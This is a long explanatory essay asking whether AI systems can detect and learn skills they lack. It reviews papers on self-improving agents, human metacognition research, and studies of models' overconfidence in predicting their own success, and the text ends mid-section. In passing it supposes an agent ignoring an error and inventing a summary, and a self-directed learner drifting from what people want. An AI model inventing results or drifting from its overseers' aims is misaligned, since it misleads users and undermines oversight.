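# Can AI systems notice a skill they lack and teach it to themselves?

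## What exactly is claimed, and what would refute it?

Every large language model, a program that reads and produces text, has skill deficits, meaning kinds of task that it reliably fails. A person who keeps failing at something can often notice it, work out what is missing and practise until the failures stop. Researchers disagree about whether an AI system can do the same, which they discuss under names such as self-improvement, autonomous learning and metacognitive learning (metacognition is monitoring and controlling one's own thinking). They disagree partly because people who say "AI cannot do this" often mean different things by it. They may have different systems, different skills or different amounts of human help in mind.

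### How a model gets a skill, and why learning then stops

A model's skills lie in its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds. An algorithm, rather than a developer, sets these numbers during training. It compares the model's output with the output the developers wanted and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In the first stage, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, a model trains on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The model acquires skills such as conjugating French verbs during this stage.

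Post-training, everything after that first run, turns the raw model into a usable one. Developers may use fine-tuning, further training on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the scoring.

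After training, the weights stop changing. When somebody uses the model, the computer reads the weights to calculate an answer but doesn't alter them. Changing them takes a separate training process with its own examples, measure of success and chips. Developers also test a model before they release it, and a model that changed with every conversation would soon differ from the one they tested. Training on new material can also make a model lose old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To limit this, developers can mix old examples into the new training or penalise changes that move the model far from its earlier behaviour. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) call both methods partial solutions in *Position*, a paper on self-improving agents, and leave open whether either would keep working over a long run of self-improvement.

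"Frozen" does not mean frozen for good. Developers collect feedback after release and issue updates, often through more fine-tuning. But the developers decide when to do this and what to train on. (Continual learning, in which a system would learn throughout its use and keep its earlier skills, is the subject of a dispute of its own.)

### Where a new skill can go

The context, which is the text the model has available while working, does change during use. A user can paste a grammar table into the context and the model can use it at once. The table is lost when the session ends unless something saves it. This is usually done by the harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a harness typically handles prompts, memory, tool use and security, and it can consist of plain language or code. The model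 and harness together make an agent. An agent can run a program, read the error message, save a corrected version and open it again next week. It can then do something it could not do before, although its weights have not changed.

A new skill therefore has four possible homes:

| Place | What goes there | How long it lasts | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Explanations, examples, notes on failed attempts | Until the session ends | Facts and hints for the task at hand |
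| Skill file | Written instructions, sometimes with code, that the agent loads for later tasks | Until somebody deletes it | Procedures that fit into words |
| Code | A new tool, or a change to the harness | Until somebody deletes it | Work that a program can do exactly |
| Weights | The result of training, or of a direct edit to chosen weights | Until the next change to the weights | Abilities that resist description, such as fluency |

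Much of the confusion about self-teaching comes from disagreement over which rows count as learning. Someone who counts only the last row will say that a deployed model learns nothing, while someone who counts all four will point to agents that save notes and tools every day. Liu and van der Schaar count all four and treat training and saved material as complementary. In their view, fine-tuning refines core reasoning, and memory is a less resource-intensive way to accumulate facts and reusable tools.

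### The claim in its holders' words

In *Toward Autonomy*, a two-page paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Conway-Smith and West (2024) write that language models "lack robust metacognitive learning abilities" and depend on algorithms and prompts that people provide. They distinguish learning to do a task better from learning how to learn it better, and their claim is about the second. They argue that people can find out which learning strategy works best in which situation and can practise a good strategy until it becomes automatic, while language models can do neither.

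They do grant that ChatGPT can give sound metacognitive advice. When they asked it how to write a scientific abstract, it recommended settling the structure beforehand and keeping the objective in view. But they object that a strategy in a prompt influences the model's work only moderately and does not guide it. In their view, the person writing the prompts does the real metacognition by watching the answers and adjusting the instructions.

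The paper reports no experiment. Conway-Smith and West propose adding a separate module to store strategies and reinforce the successful ones. This remedy narrows their claim a good deal, because their "cannot" then applies to a bare language model, and they expect a larger system containing one to do better. A 2024 paper could hardly settle whether today's harnesses already amount to such a module. Conway-Smith's doctoral thesis, *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), repeats the claim that language models cannot refine their own strategies over time without humans in the loop. He takes this from other researchers' work and adds no new test. He also writes, more cautiously, that current systems do not show such learning "in a robust way".

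Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) make a broader version of the claim in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They say AI models "learn essentially *nothing*" once deployed, because the field has outsourced learning to the engineers who collect the data, design the training and decide when to repeat it. They name three abilities that animals have and current AI lacks: choosing what to learn from, switching between ways of learning, and sensing one's own performance. They acknowledge that some systems adapt during use, but call these minor variations on a rigid design. They think fully autonomous learners of broad scope are "probably decades away".

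The two camps want different things. Conway-Smith and West want a learner that improves its own learning strategies. Dupoux and colleagues want a controller that monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction error and uses them to decide when to observe, when to act and when to train. They propose to hardwire that controller, so a system built to their plan might still fail Conway-Smith and West's test.

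Other claims are milder or conditional. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, attributes the problem to systematic overconfidence, limited self-monitoring and poor calibration (calibration is how closely a model's stated chances of success match its actual success rate). These are weaknesses that could shrink. In its coverage of a test of three models from 2025, The Stack, a technology news outlet, wrote "Reasoning models cannot determine when or how to revise what they have learned". But the researchers suggested that language models will remain unable to do this until they gain metacognitive abilities, such as planning their own experiments.

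### Loops that people design and loops that the agent runs

Liu and van der Schaar, who presented their paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), give the claim its most usable form. They require three things of a self-improving agent:

- Metacognitive knowledge: the agent can assess its own abilities, the demands of a task and the learning strategies open to it.
- Metacognitive planning: it decides what to learn and how.
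- Metacognitive evaluation: it tracks its progress, judges whether the plan worked and revises later plans accordingly.

Their example is an athlete taking up a new sport. She knows that she has endurance but little agility, plans her training around that, tracks how often her passes succeed, and looks for a coach when practising alone stops helping.

Almost every self-improving agent goes through some loop of this kind. Liu and van der Schaar ask who runs it. In an extrinsic loop, people have decided in advance which tasks the agent practises, by what method, and what counts as success. In an intrinsic loop, the agent makes those decisions while it learns. On their account, a loop can be intrinsic even if people built the agent and told it to reflect. All agents have human origins, so the distinction depends on whether the agent or an outside mechanism makes the choices that shape its learning.

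Two of their cases differ in how much the system directs its own learning. STaR, a 2022 method, trains a model to reason by having it attempt problems with known answers, then fine-tuning it on the attempts that reached the right answer. The model improves, but it never assesses its own abilities or picks a method, so the loop is extrinsic. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, keeps track of what it can do, picks its next task and saves each new skill as a small program. It outperformed versions that followed a curriculum designed by experts, but it kept the way of learning its designers had set.

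Liu and van der Schaar argue that extrinsic loops have two weaknesses. They may fail in a new domain, because a loop that relies on an answer key cannot work where no key exists. They may also stop working as the agent improves, because further self-training helps little once the agent can produce answers that it cannot judge. Liu and van der Schaar conclude that lasting improvement needs intrinsic control, but they admit that their comparison of cases is preliminary. The systems compared also differ in much besides who controls the loop. They say that many of the ingredients for intrinsic control are already present in language models, and they do not claim that these models are incapable of it. The largest gap they see is that few systems, if any, change *how* they learn when conditions change.

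### Six steps and two examples

To teach itself a skill, a system must notice that it fails, diagnose what is missing, plan a remedy, acquire the skill, check that it works and keep it. It may be able to do some of these things without the rest.

Suppose an engineering firm asks an agent to summarise ten years of sensor logs stored in an old file format that none of the agent's tools can open. The agent can easily notice the problem because its first attempt produces an error message, though it might still ignore the error and invent a summary. To diagnose the problem, it has to tell an unknown format from a damaged file or a missing password, perhaps by comparing several logs byte by byte. It might plan to search for documentation and, failing that, to write a converter. Acquiring the skill means writing perhaps a hundred lines of code. The agent can check its converter fairly well without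 help by confirming that the timestamps run in order and that the number of records matches the count in the file's header. It keeps the skill by saving the converter with a note on when to use it.

Suppose a clinic asks a model to translate its leaflets into a language with very little text online. No error message appears this time, and the translation looks fluent to a reader who doesn't know the language. Such weaknesses are common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an evaluation across 83 languages in which models did substantially worse where digital text was scarce, and another study in which they correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. The problem is also harder to diagnose, because the model could be weak in vocabulary or verb endings, or not know how people there talk about illness. A dictionary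 in the context may help with vocabulary, but fluency probably takes training on thousands of sentences that the model finds or generates. To check its work, the model needs a verifier, meaning whatever decides whether an answer is right, such as a fluent speaker or a set of trusted translations. If it grades its own work, it will probably miss its own errors. Keeping the skill requires changing the weights without making the model worse at other languages, and then deploying the changed model.

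Both examples call for the same six steps, but success with the file format is weak evidence that a system could learn the language. The file itself provides feedback and the remedy fits in a short program, and neither is true of the language.

### How much help is allowed

Conway-Smith and West remark that people get most of their learning strategies from teachers and books. Human learners would therefore also fail a test that allowed no outside help, so it is more useful to record who did what. The answers to four questions determine how autonomous the learner was in any experiment.

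**Who starts the process?** An agent may start learning on its own after a run of failures, or only when a person launches a training routine. An agent that is told to learn can still act autonomously if the instruction is vague enough. For example, if a user tells it to improve wherever it is weak, it has to notice and diagnose its own weaknesses, which it wouldn't have to do if the user told it to learn a particular language.

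Systems differ in who chooses the skill to be learned. In STaR, the researchers chose it by choosing the problems, while in Voyager the agent chose its next task inside a game that people had picked.

**Who supplies the verifier?** A verifier can hide a great deal of human work. Someone who provides a thousand problems with an answer key has both chosen the skill to be learned and defined success.

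An agent can usually save a file, but in many products only the developer can change the model's weights. An agent might therefore work out the right training plan for a rare language and be unable to carry it out. That agent lacks permission, so a fair test of its ability would give it access to the weights.

Liu and van der Schaar warn that an agent that alone controls its own learning could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from what people want from it. In one arrangement they consider, people set the goals and limits, and the agent manages its learning within them.

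### What would count against the claim

The statement that language models don't notice a missing skill and teach it to themselves can mean two things. The strong claim is that they cannot do this. The weak claim is that they do not do it reliably unless people set things up for them.

The strong claim is trivially true of a bare model, because producing an answer does not change the weights and nothing is saved without a harness. The claim is worth debating for agents, and a single clean counterexample would refute it. The agent would first have to fail some kind of task reliably. Then, without anyone telling it which skill it lacked or giving it a lesson, it would have to do clearly better on a held-out test, made of problems kept from the learner and used only to measure improvement. The test would have to take place in a fresh session, so that the old context could not help. The agent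 would also have to beat an identical agent that had spent the same time just making more attempts, because extra attempts can raise a score without any learning. A long record of failures would not prove that self-teaching is impossible. Such a proof would have to show a barrier that no harness or training method can get around, and none of the papers above offers one.

There is already some evidence against the claim that AI systems cannot do the first two steps at all. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents allowed to rewrite their own code added ways to measure their performance and diagnose their faulty behaviour, though nobody had told them to. This finding comes from a qualitative reading of the code changes, and people had set the task (in one run, grading Olympiad-level mathematics). It also doesn't show how often an agent would complete all six steps.

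The weak claim is about success rates, so one success would not refute it. To refute it, outsiders would have to pick many skills that the agent lacks and its builders had not prepared for, including some for which no program can score the answers, and find that the agent learns most of them without anyone naming targets or supplying verifiers. They would also have to count any damage to old skills. Testing human learners with the same materials and time would show what success rate "reliably" can reasonably mean.

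Completing all six steps is harder than it looks, because the success rates multiply. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the whole sequence about 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). To complete it 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 98% at every step. This is only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent and a good check can send the agent back for another try. But it shows why agents can do impressively on single steps and still do poorly overall.

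Dupoux and colleagues, and Liu and van der Schaar, all propose testing the parts as well as the whole. For the whole, Dupoux and colleagues suggest comparing how many trials people and machines need to learn a new video game, or how many hours of exposure they need to acquire a language. Liu and van der Schaar suggest measuring how fast an agent learns a task it has never seen. The parts are harder to test, because an examiner can't say that an agent planned badly without knowing that a better plan was available, and the test has to change as the agent improves.

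The weak claim may also be false for some skills and true for others. An agent that reliably writes itself a converter for any file format would refute the claim for deficits that code can fix, but would not settle it for the rare language.

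## How do people notice a missing skill and acquire it?

To say whether AI systems teach themselves "reliably", we need to know how well people do it. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly by giving university students word lists and short tests. They know a good deal about how learners judge their progress and choose what to practise, but much less about how people decide to learn something in the first place.

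### Monitoring and control

The developmental psychologist John Flavell introduced the term metacognition in the 1970s. In one of his experiments, children studied a set of items until they felt sure they could recall them all. The older children were usually right, but the younger ones usually weren't.

In 1990 Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens turned the idea into a model with two levels. The object level does the work, such as reading a chapter or memorising words. The meta level keeps a simplified picture of how that work is going. Monitoring updates this picture with information from the object level. Control is the meta level's influence on the work, such as a decision to continue, stop or try another method. *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts* gives the example of a student who judges that she couldn't answer exam questions about a concept,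 so she studies it again and understands it better.

Psychologists often measure monitoring with a judgement of learning, in which learners rate how likely they are to remember something later. These ratings predict memory better when learners make them after a delay, according to *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*. Learners exercise control when they choose how long to study each item and which items to restudy. Metcalfe (2009), in *Metacognitive Judgments and Control of Study*, argues that the judgements cause these choices. But the judgements don't fully determine the choices. *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* points out that someone may give 40 out of 60 items a low rating and still be reluctant to restudy all 40, because that takes effort or seems unlikely to help.

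A learner's confidence can be accurate in two ways. Someone who expects to recall 60% of a list of words and does so is well calibrated, even if she has no idea which words she will miss. Discrimination means being more confident about the words she gets right than about those she gets wrong. It is more useful for deciding what to practise because it helps her identify the words she doesn't know.

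### What to study next

Two accounts describe what the student does once she knows which words she hasn't learned. According to the discrepancy reduction account, people compare each item with a target level and spend the most time on whatever is furthest from it. In the region of proximal learning account, people skip what they already know, start with the easiest of the rest and move on to harder material later. On this view, the best material is just beyond what the learner can already do.

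The older evidence favoured discrepancy reduction. A 2000 review covered 46 experimental conditions from 19 reports, and in 35 of those conditions people spent the most time on the hardest items. But nearly all the supporting studies showed one item at a time and let people look for as long as they liked, so time spent on a hopeless word didn't reduce the time available for others. Metcalfe (2002), in *Is Study Time Allocated Selectively to a Region of Proximal Learning?*, found that people preferred easy and medium items when time was very short and shifted to harder ones as they got more time. The goal matters as well. Kornell and Bjork (2007) describe learners who had to choose among words they had just failed to recall, with too little room to master them all, and who chose the easiest.

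None of this shows that people choose well what to study. To test whether they do, Metcalfe and Kornell (2003), in *The Dynamics of Learning and Allocation of Study Time*, set the study times instead of letting students choose them. Twelve students at Columbia University studied English–Spanish word pairs at three levels of difficulty. The two words in an easy pair tended to look alike, those in a medium pair could be linked through another English word, and those in a hard pair had neither aid. In each condition, the computer showed the pairs of one level for 10 seconds each and all others for 1 second each.

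Students recalled 32% of the words when the medium pairs got the extra time, 27% when the easy pairs did and 25% when the hard pairs did. Only the difference between medium and hard was statistically significant. Students had apparently learned most of what they could from the easy pairs within a second, and ten seconds was too short for the hard ones. In a companion experiment, another twelve students divided their own time and spent most of it on the medium pairs, which was roughly the right choice.

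These studies used small samples and very short sessions, so they don't show that hard material is a waste of time. A language learner has months to study and has to learn the hard words eventually. But the results do undermine the rule "always work on your worst weakness". To follow a better rule, a learner has to estimate how fast she would improve as well as how bad she is now. *A Region of Proximal Learning model of study time allocation* (Metcalfe and Kornell, 2005) builds this into its theory, in which people stop working on an item when they feel that they are no longer making progress.

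In a 1972 study of English–German vocabulary, described by Metcalfe and Kornell, the psychologist Richard Atkinson measured how far learners fall short of the best choice of what to study. Students who picked their own words did 53% better than students for whom a computer picked at random. When the computer used a model of each student's memory to favour half-learned words, the gain over random selection was 108%. Atkinson concluded that learners are poor judges of what to study. Metcalfe and Kornell suspect that his instructions handicapped the students, since he told them to concentrate on words they did not know, and they may have divided their time equally among all of those. Even so, his figures show that learners choose better than chance and that a good teacher, in this case a program, can choose better than they do.

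Poor control over studying can also keep people from learning as much as they could. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2011), in *Metacognitive Regulation of Text Learning on Screen vs on Paper*, found that students learned equally well from screen and paper when the experimenters fixed the study time. When the students set their own time, they did worse on screen, where they predicted their results less accurately and managed their time more erratically.

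### How well people judge their own skill

The best-known evidence that people miss their own deficits comes from *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999). It tested Cornell University undergraduates on humour (65 students), logical reasoning (45), grammar (84) and a second kind of logic puzzle (140), then asked them to rate themselves. Across the four studies, students in the bottom quarter put themselves at the 62nd percentile on average but scored at the 12th, meaning that they did better than about 12% of the group.

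Kruger and Dunning explain this as a double burden. Someone who doesn't know a grammatical rule will break it and also fail to see that the sentence is wrong. In the grammar study, they invited the weakest and strongest students back to mark five other students' tests. The weakest marked less accurately than the strongest, and they did not lower their self-ratings after seeing better answers than their own.

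Critics replied that much of this pattern is a statistical artefact. Self-ratings track scores only loosely, so the self-ratings of the lowest scorers will lie closer to the average than their scores do, which looks like overconfidence. The same effect, regression to the mean, makes the top scorers look modest. People also tend to rate themselves above average, which makes the error at the bottom much larger than the error at the top. Krueger and Mueller made this argument in 2002 and showed that much of the pattern in two data sets disappeared once they corrected for the unreliability of the tests. An article in Fortune (2023) objects to the percentile scale itself. The weakest and strongest students made nearly the same guess, the 62nd and 68th percentiles, and anyone in the bottom quarter who guesses that high must be wrong by about 50 points.

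Burson, Larrick and Klayman raised another objection in 2006. They found that everyone rated themselves low compared with others on tasks that seemed hard, so the worst performers looked accurate and the best looked far too modest.

Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008) answered both groups in *Why the unskilled are unaware*. Dunning and Kruger co-wrote the paper, so it was a defence and not an independent check. The team studied real course exams and debating tournaments, corrected for unreliable tests and, in other studies, offered incentives for accurate self-ratings. They report that poor performers still overrated themselves, even when they estimated their own scores without comparing themselves with others.

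The fourth of the original studies seems the hardest for critics to explain away. Students solved puzzles about which of four cards one must turn over to test a rule. The bottom quarter thought they had solved 5.5 out of 10, but had solved 0.3. Kruger and Dunning then gave a random half of all the students about ten minutes of written training in this kind of logic, and gave the rest an unrelated task. All the students then reviewed their earlier answers. In the bottom quarter, trained students correctly judged 9.3 of their 10 answers as right or wrong, compared with 3.5 for untrained students. The trained students lowered their estimates of their own scores from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. Regression to the mean cannot produce a difference between two randomly assigned groups. This comparison included only 37 students, but the effect was very large.

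The famous 50-point gap is therefore a poor measure of how unaware people are of their weaknesses, but the evidence does support the narrower finding that people who lack the relevant knowledge have trouble telling their right answers from their wrong ones. These students also departed from the order of the six steps, because they noticed they had lacked the skill only after someone taught it to them.

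People do notice some gaps without help. Kruger and Dunning remark that most people know they can't translate Slovenian proverbs, because no answer comes to mind. A golfer who understands the game can see when she has hit a bad shot. Gaps are dangerous when a person knows enough to produce an answer but not enough to check it, as in the clinic example, where the translation was fluent but faulty. Feedback from others would help, but people seldom give blunt criticism. Even when they do, the cause of a failure is hard to diagnose, because it could be bad luck or too little effort as easily as a missing skill.

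### Misjudging how learning works

A learner can also be wrong about what practice will achieve. Karpicke and Roediger (2008), in *The Critical Importance of Retrieval for Learning*, had 40 undergraduates learn 40 Swahili–English word pairs in alternating periods of study and testing. Once a student had recalled a pair, how it was handled depended on the student's group. By the end of the session, nearly everyone had recalled every word at least once. The students then predicted how many they would remember a week later.

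| After the first correct recall | Average study and test trials | Predicted recall after a week | Actual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study and test again | 320 | 52% | about 80% |
| Only test again | 237 | 51% | about 80% |
| Only study again | 243 | 55% | 36% |
| Drop the pair | 155 | 51% | 33% |

Repeated testing more than doubled the number of words students remembered, but all four groups had predicted they would remember about half. Students who kept studying words they had already recalled, without being tested on them again, remembered hardly more than students who dropped those words, despite nearly 90 more trials.

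*The Critical Importance of Retrieval—and Spacing—for Learning*, by other researchers, repeated the experiment and got the same result. But the groups also differed in how much time passed between encounters with the same word. When a second experiment made these gaps equal, further study helped too. So testing does help, but the claim that further study does nothing was too strong.

Students probably get this wrong because they go by how easy the work feels. *Learning Through Retrieval Variability* reports that learners often give high ratings to study that feels easy, even when they retain little, and low ratings to difficulties that help them. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) conclude in a review that people often have a faulty mental model of how they learn, which leads them to misjudge and mismanage their learning. A good study session and a bad one can look the same on the day, and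 only a later test reveals the difference. A learner who sees no need for such a test will keep using the worse method.

### How practice makes a skill automatic

Remembering a rule is different from being able to use it quickly. A beginner in Spanish who wants to say "I speak" recalls the verb *hablar*, removes the ending and adds *-o*. After hundreds of repetitions, she just says *hablo*. The psychologist John Anderson explained such changes as a kind of compilation, in which steps repeatedly carried out together merge into one direct response. Gordon Logan proposed instead that every repetition leaves a memory, and that eventually remembering the answer becomes faster than working it out. Both accounts predict that practice makes a skill faster and frees attention for other things.

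Automatic skills need consistent practice. In experiments that Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin published in 1977, people searched displays for certain letters. The search became fast and nearly effortless after many trials if the same letters were always the targets, but it stayed slow if targets and distractors kept swapping roles. When the experimenters reversed the roles after some 2,000 consistent trials, people did worse than they had as beginners and took a long time to recover. A habit practised in the wrong form is therefore hard to correct, so checking should start early.

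In an influential 1993 paper, Anders Ericsson and two colleagues argued that people become experts through deliberate practice, which consists of exercises, usually set by a teacher, that target a particular weakness and give quick feedback. At a music academy in Berlin, they estimated that the best violin students had practised alone for about 7,400 hours by the age of 18, compared with about 5,300 for good students and 3,400 for those training as music teachers. They concluded that differences in practice largely explain why experts perform better than others.

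Later work lowered that estimate. Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled 88 studies in 2014 and found that practice accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in performance in games, about a fifth in music and sport, around 5% in education and 1% or less in the professions. When Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the violin study in 2019, the best players had practised no more than the good ones. Ericsson objected that the pooled studies counted as practice many activities that no teacher had designed. That is a fair point about the definition, but a stricter one leaves fewer studies to rely on. Most of the evidence is also correlational, and people may practise more because they are improving quickly. The evidence supports the claim that targeted practice with feedback helps, most clearly where the rules are stable and results are quick to see, but not that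 enough practice will make anyone an expert.

### The standard for AI systems

People are poor judges of their own knowledge and learning. They overrate themselves where they know least, misjudge which study methods work, and learn faster when someone who knows the subject chooses the exercises.

People seem able to take up the guitar or a language without being told to, choose how to practise, and keep some of the skill for years. Psychologists have measured some of these abilities much more thoroughly than others. Experiments on study choice show that people can direct their own practice with some success, although the material is mostly vocabulary. Karpicke and Roediger found that people retained between a third and four fifths of the material after one week, depending on the method.

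The vocabulary experiments barely test diagnosis, because a word list already divides the skill into separate items. The experiments also don't test whether people start learning unasked, since the students came for course credit or by invitation and the experimenter gave them the task. The evidence that people do start unasked comes mainly from everyday observation and from surveys in which adults report what they have taught themselves, and such surveys tend to miss gaps that people never noticed. None of the experiments followed learners through all six steps, so they don't show how often people who lack a skill acquire it unaided.

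## Can a model tell in advance what it cannot do?

An agent gets an error message when it can't open a file, but it may get no sign that a program it wrote is subtly wrong. Some failures cost money or do damage before anyone spots them. A system that could predict its failures would notice its weaknesses sooner and with less harm. Researchers usually test this by asking a model to estimate its chance of success on each of hundreds of tasks, having it attempt them, and comparing the estimates with the results.

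### Calibration and discrimination

As with human learners, a model's estimates can be well calibrated, meaning that they match its overall success rate, without separating the tasks it will solve from those it will fail. A model is overconfident if its average estimate is higher than the share of tasks it solves. The usual measure of discrimination, or how well the estimates separate solved tasks from failed ones, is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

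Suppose someone offers a model 200 tasks, of which it can solve 80, or 40%. Its average estimate of its chance of success is 70%, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. It gains a point for each success and loses a point for each failed attempt. If it accepts every task, it scores −40 (80 − 120). If it refuses every task, it scores 0. If it predicted every outcome correctly, it would accept only the 80 solvable tasks and score +80.

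With these stakes, a task is worth attempting if the chance of success is above 50%. Four models that follow this rule show how calibration and discrimination combine:

| Model | Estimate for solvable tasks | Estimate for the others | Overconfidence | AUROC | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 30 points | 0.5 | −40 |
| B | 85% | 60% | 30 points | 1 | −40 |
| C | 40% | 40% | none on average | 0.5 | 0 |
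| D | 55% | 30% | none on average | 1 | +80 |

Model B ranks the tasks perfectly but loses as much as Model A, because even its lower estimate is above 50%. Its user could fix this by letting it accept only tasks with an estimate above 75%. No such rule would help Model A, because its estimates don't indicate which tasks it can do. Discrimination is therefore more useful for finding gaps, while anyone with a record of past results can correct estimates that are consistently too high.

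Real models fall in between. A model that accepts 60 of the 80 solvable tasks and 50 of the other 120 earns only 10 points, although its decisions have an AUROC of about 0.67, well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Research on this question goes back at least to 2022, when Saurav Kadavath and colleagues published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They distinguished the chance that an answer the model has written is true from the chance that the model knows the answer. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Kadavath's team found that larger models were better at evaluating their answers and at predicting the limits of their competence. Later studies moved from knowledge questions to multi-step tasks.

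### Predicting success at programming

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. In their first experiment, they showed each model 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench and asked it to estimate its chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The models attempted the tasks separately from making the predictions. The researchers switched off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in hidden text before it answers, because a model could have used it to solve the task before making its prediction.

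Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at predicting their results than weaker ones, which differs from the 2022 finding about larger models. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and ranked tasks better than weaker Claude models, but most Claude models still ranked them less well than several Llama and GPT models.

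In another experiment, ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a fault in an existing program. The models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as running a command, and gave a new estimate after each one. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know a task, but all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which improved their discrimination at first. But their confidence also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and their discrimination fell below its starting level. Most OpenAI models discriminated better as they worked. Some models used extended reasoning, which did not help.

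### What models learn from failing

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models learn to turn down work after losing money on similar jobs. They offered models nine contracts in a row, each for a BigCodeBench task. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. Its earlier contracts, programs and results stayed in its context.

Half of the tasks were solvable, so a model would earn nothing on average if it accepted every contract or refused every one, and 50 cents per contract if it accepted only the tasks it could solve. Each model completed 512 sequences, one for each of the 2^9 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

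GPT-4.1 accepted almost as many contracts at the end as at the start, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted fewer over time. By the fifth contract it accepted about half, the ideal share, and its profit rose accordingly. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

This is learning from failure, but of a limited kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's discrimination did not improve, meaning it got no better at telling which tasks it would fail. It became more cautious in general, and this helped because its estimates already contained some information about which tasks to avoid. All of the models remained overconfident, with average estimates above 50% even though they could not do half of the tasks.

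The experiment also made it easier for models to notice what they couldn't do than it would be in ordinary work. Barkan and colleagues told the models that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence, and that they should be more judicious in future. To get an even split, the researchers also used 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every one had failed, with slight adjustments for two models released later. A model could therefore have chosen well by recognising what is hard for language models in general, without knowing anything about its own abilities.

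Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the models lost money because their estimates were wrong or because they used them poorly. For each level of earnings so far, they looked for a cut-off estimate above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

The cut-offs also reveal how a model treats risk. At the cut-off *p*, accepting and declining must be equally attractive, so

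*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*),

where *w* is the money earned so far and *u*(*w*) is how much the model values having it. If only average profit matters, the cut-off is 50%. A cut-off of 70% would mean that losing a dollar weighs 2.3 times as much as gaining one (0.7 divided by 0.3). All the models were averse to risk, which explains why a small drop in confidence could lead to a large drop in accepted contracts.

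The decisions were therefore roughly rational given the estimates, and the models lost money because the estimates were inflated. But the models gave the estimate and then the decision in the same reply, so some of the consistency may come from a model fitting its decision to the number it had just written.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and let them investigate before making an estimate. One agent attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to 107 lines of code in four files on average. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the first agent's chance of success. It did this before the work (when it could read the existing code but not run it), at three points during the work, and after the work (when it could inspect the finished change).

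| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All of these AUROC values are below the 0.67 that yielded only 10 of a possible 80 points in the example above. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, so they could vary little between tasks.

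Seeing the finished work did not improve the estimates and may have made them worse. With only 100 tasks, the differences between the earlier and later estimates could be due to chance, although they point the same way for all three models. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimated chance of success beforehand was 45%, because the work depended on knowing the exact name of an option in Chromium, the software the browser is built on. After the second agent had seen a plausible-looking solution, the estimate rose to 82%, but the solution failed. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible code distracts from what makes the task hard.

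Confidence usually fell during the work. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through a task and 17% three-quarters of the way through, which was below its actual success rate. But the drop was about as large on tasks where Claude succeeded as on tasks where it failed, so an agent that gave up whenever its confidence dropped would also have abandoned tasks it was going to complete.

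Kaddour and colleagues got better-calibrated estimates by telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of asking it whether the solution was correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered all estimates by about the same amount, which subtracting a constant could also have done. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on failed tasks than on successful ones, which suggests the models got better at distinguishing the two, but these differences could be due to chance.

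### Is confidence the right thing to ask about?

A model that estimates its chances poorly may still have information about them, because asking for a percentage may be a bad way to get that information. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models answer questions from 38 kinds of task, including chess problems and proverb translation. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with other things such as the effort the task took and its own ability.

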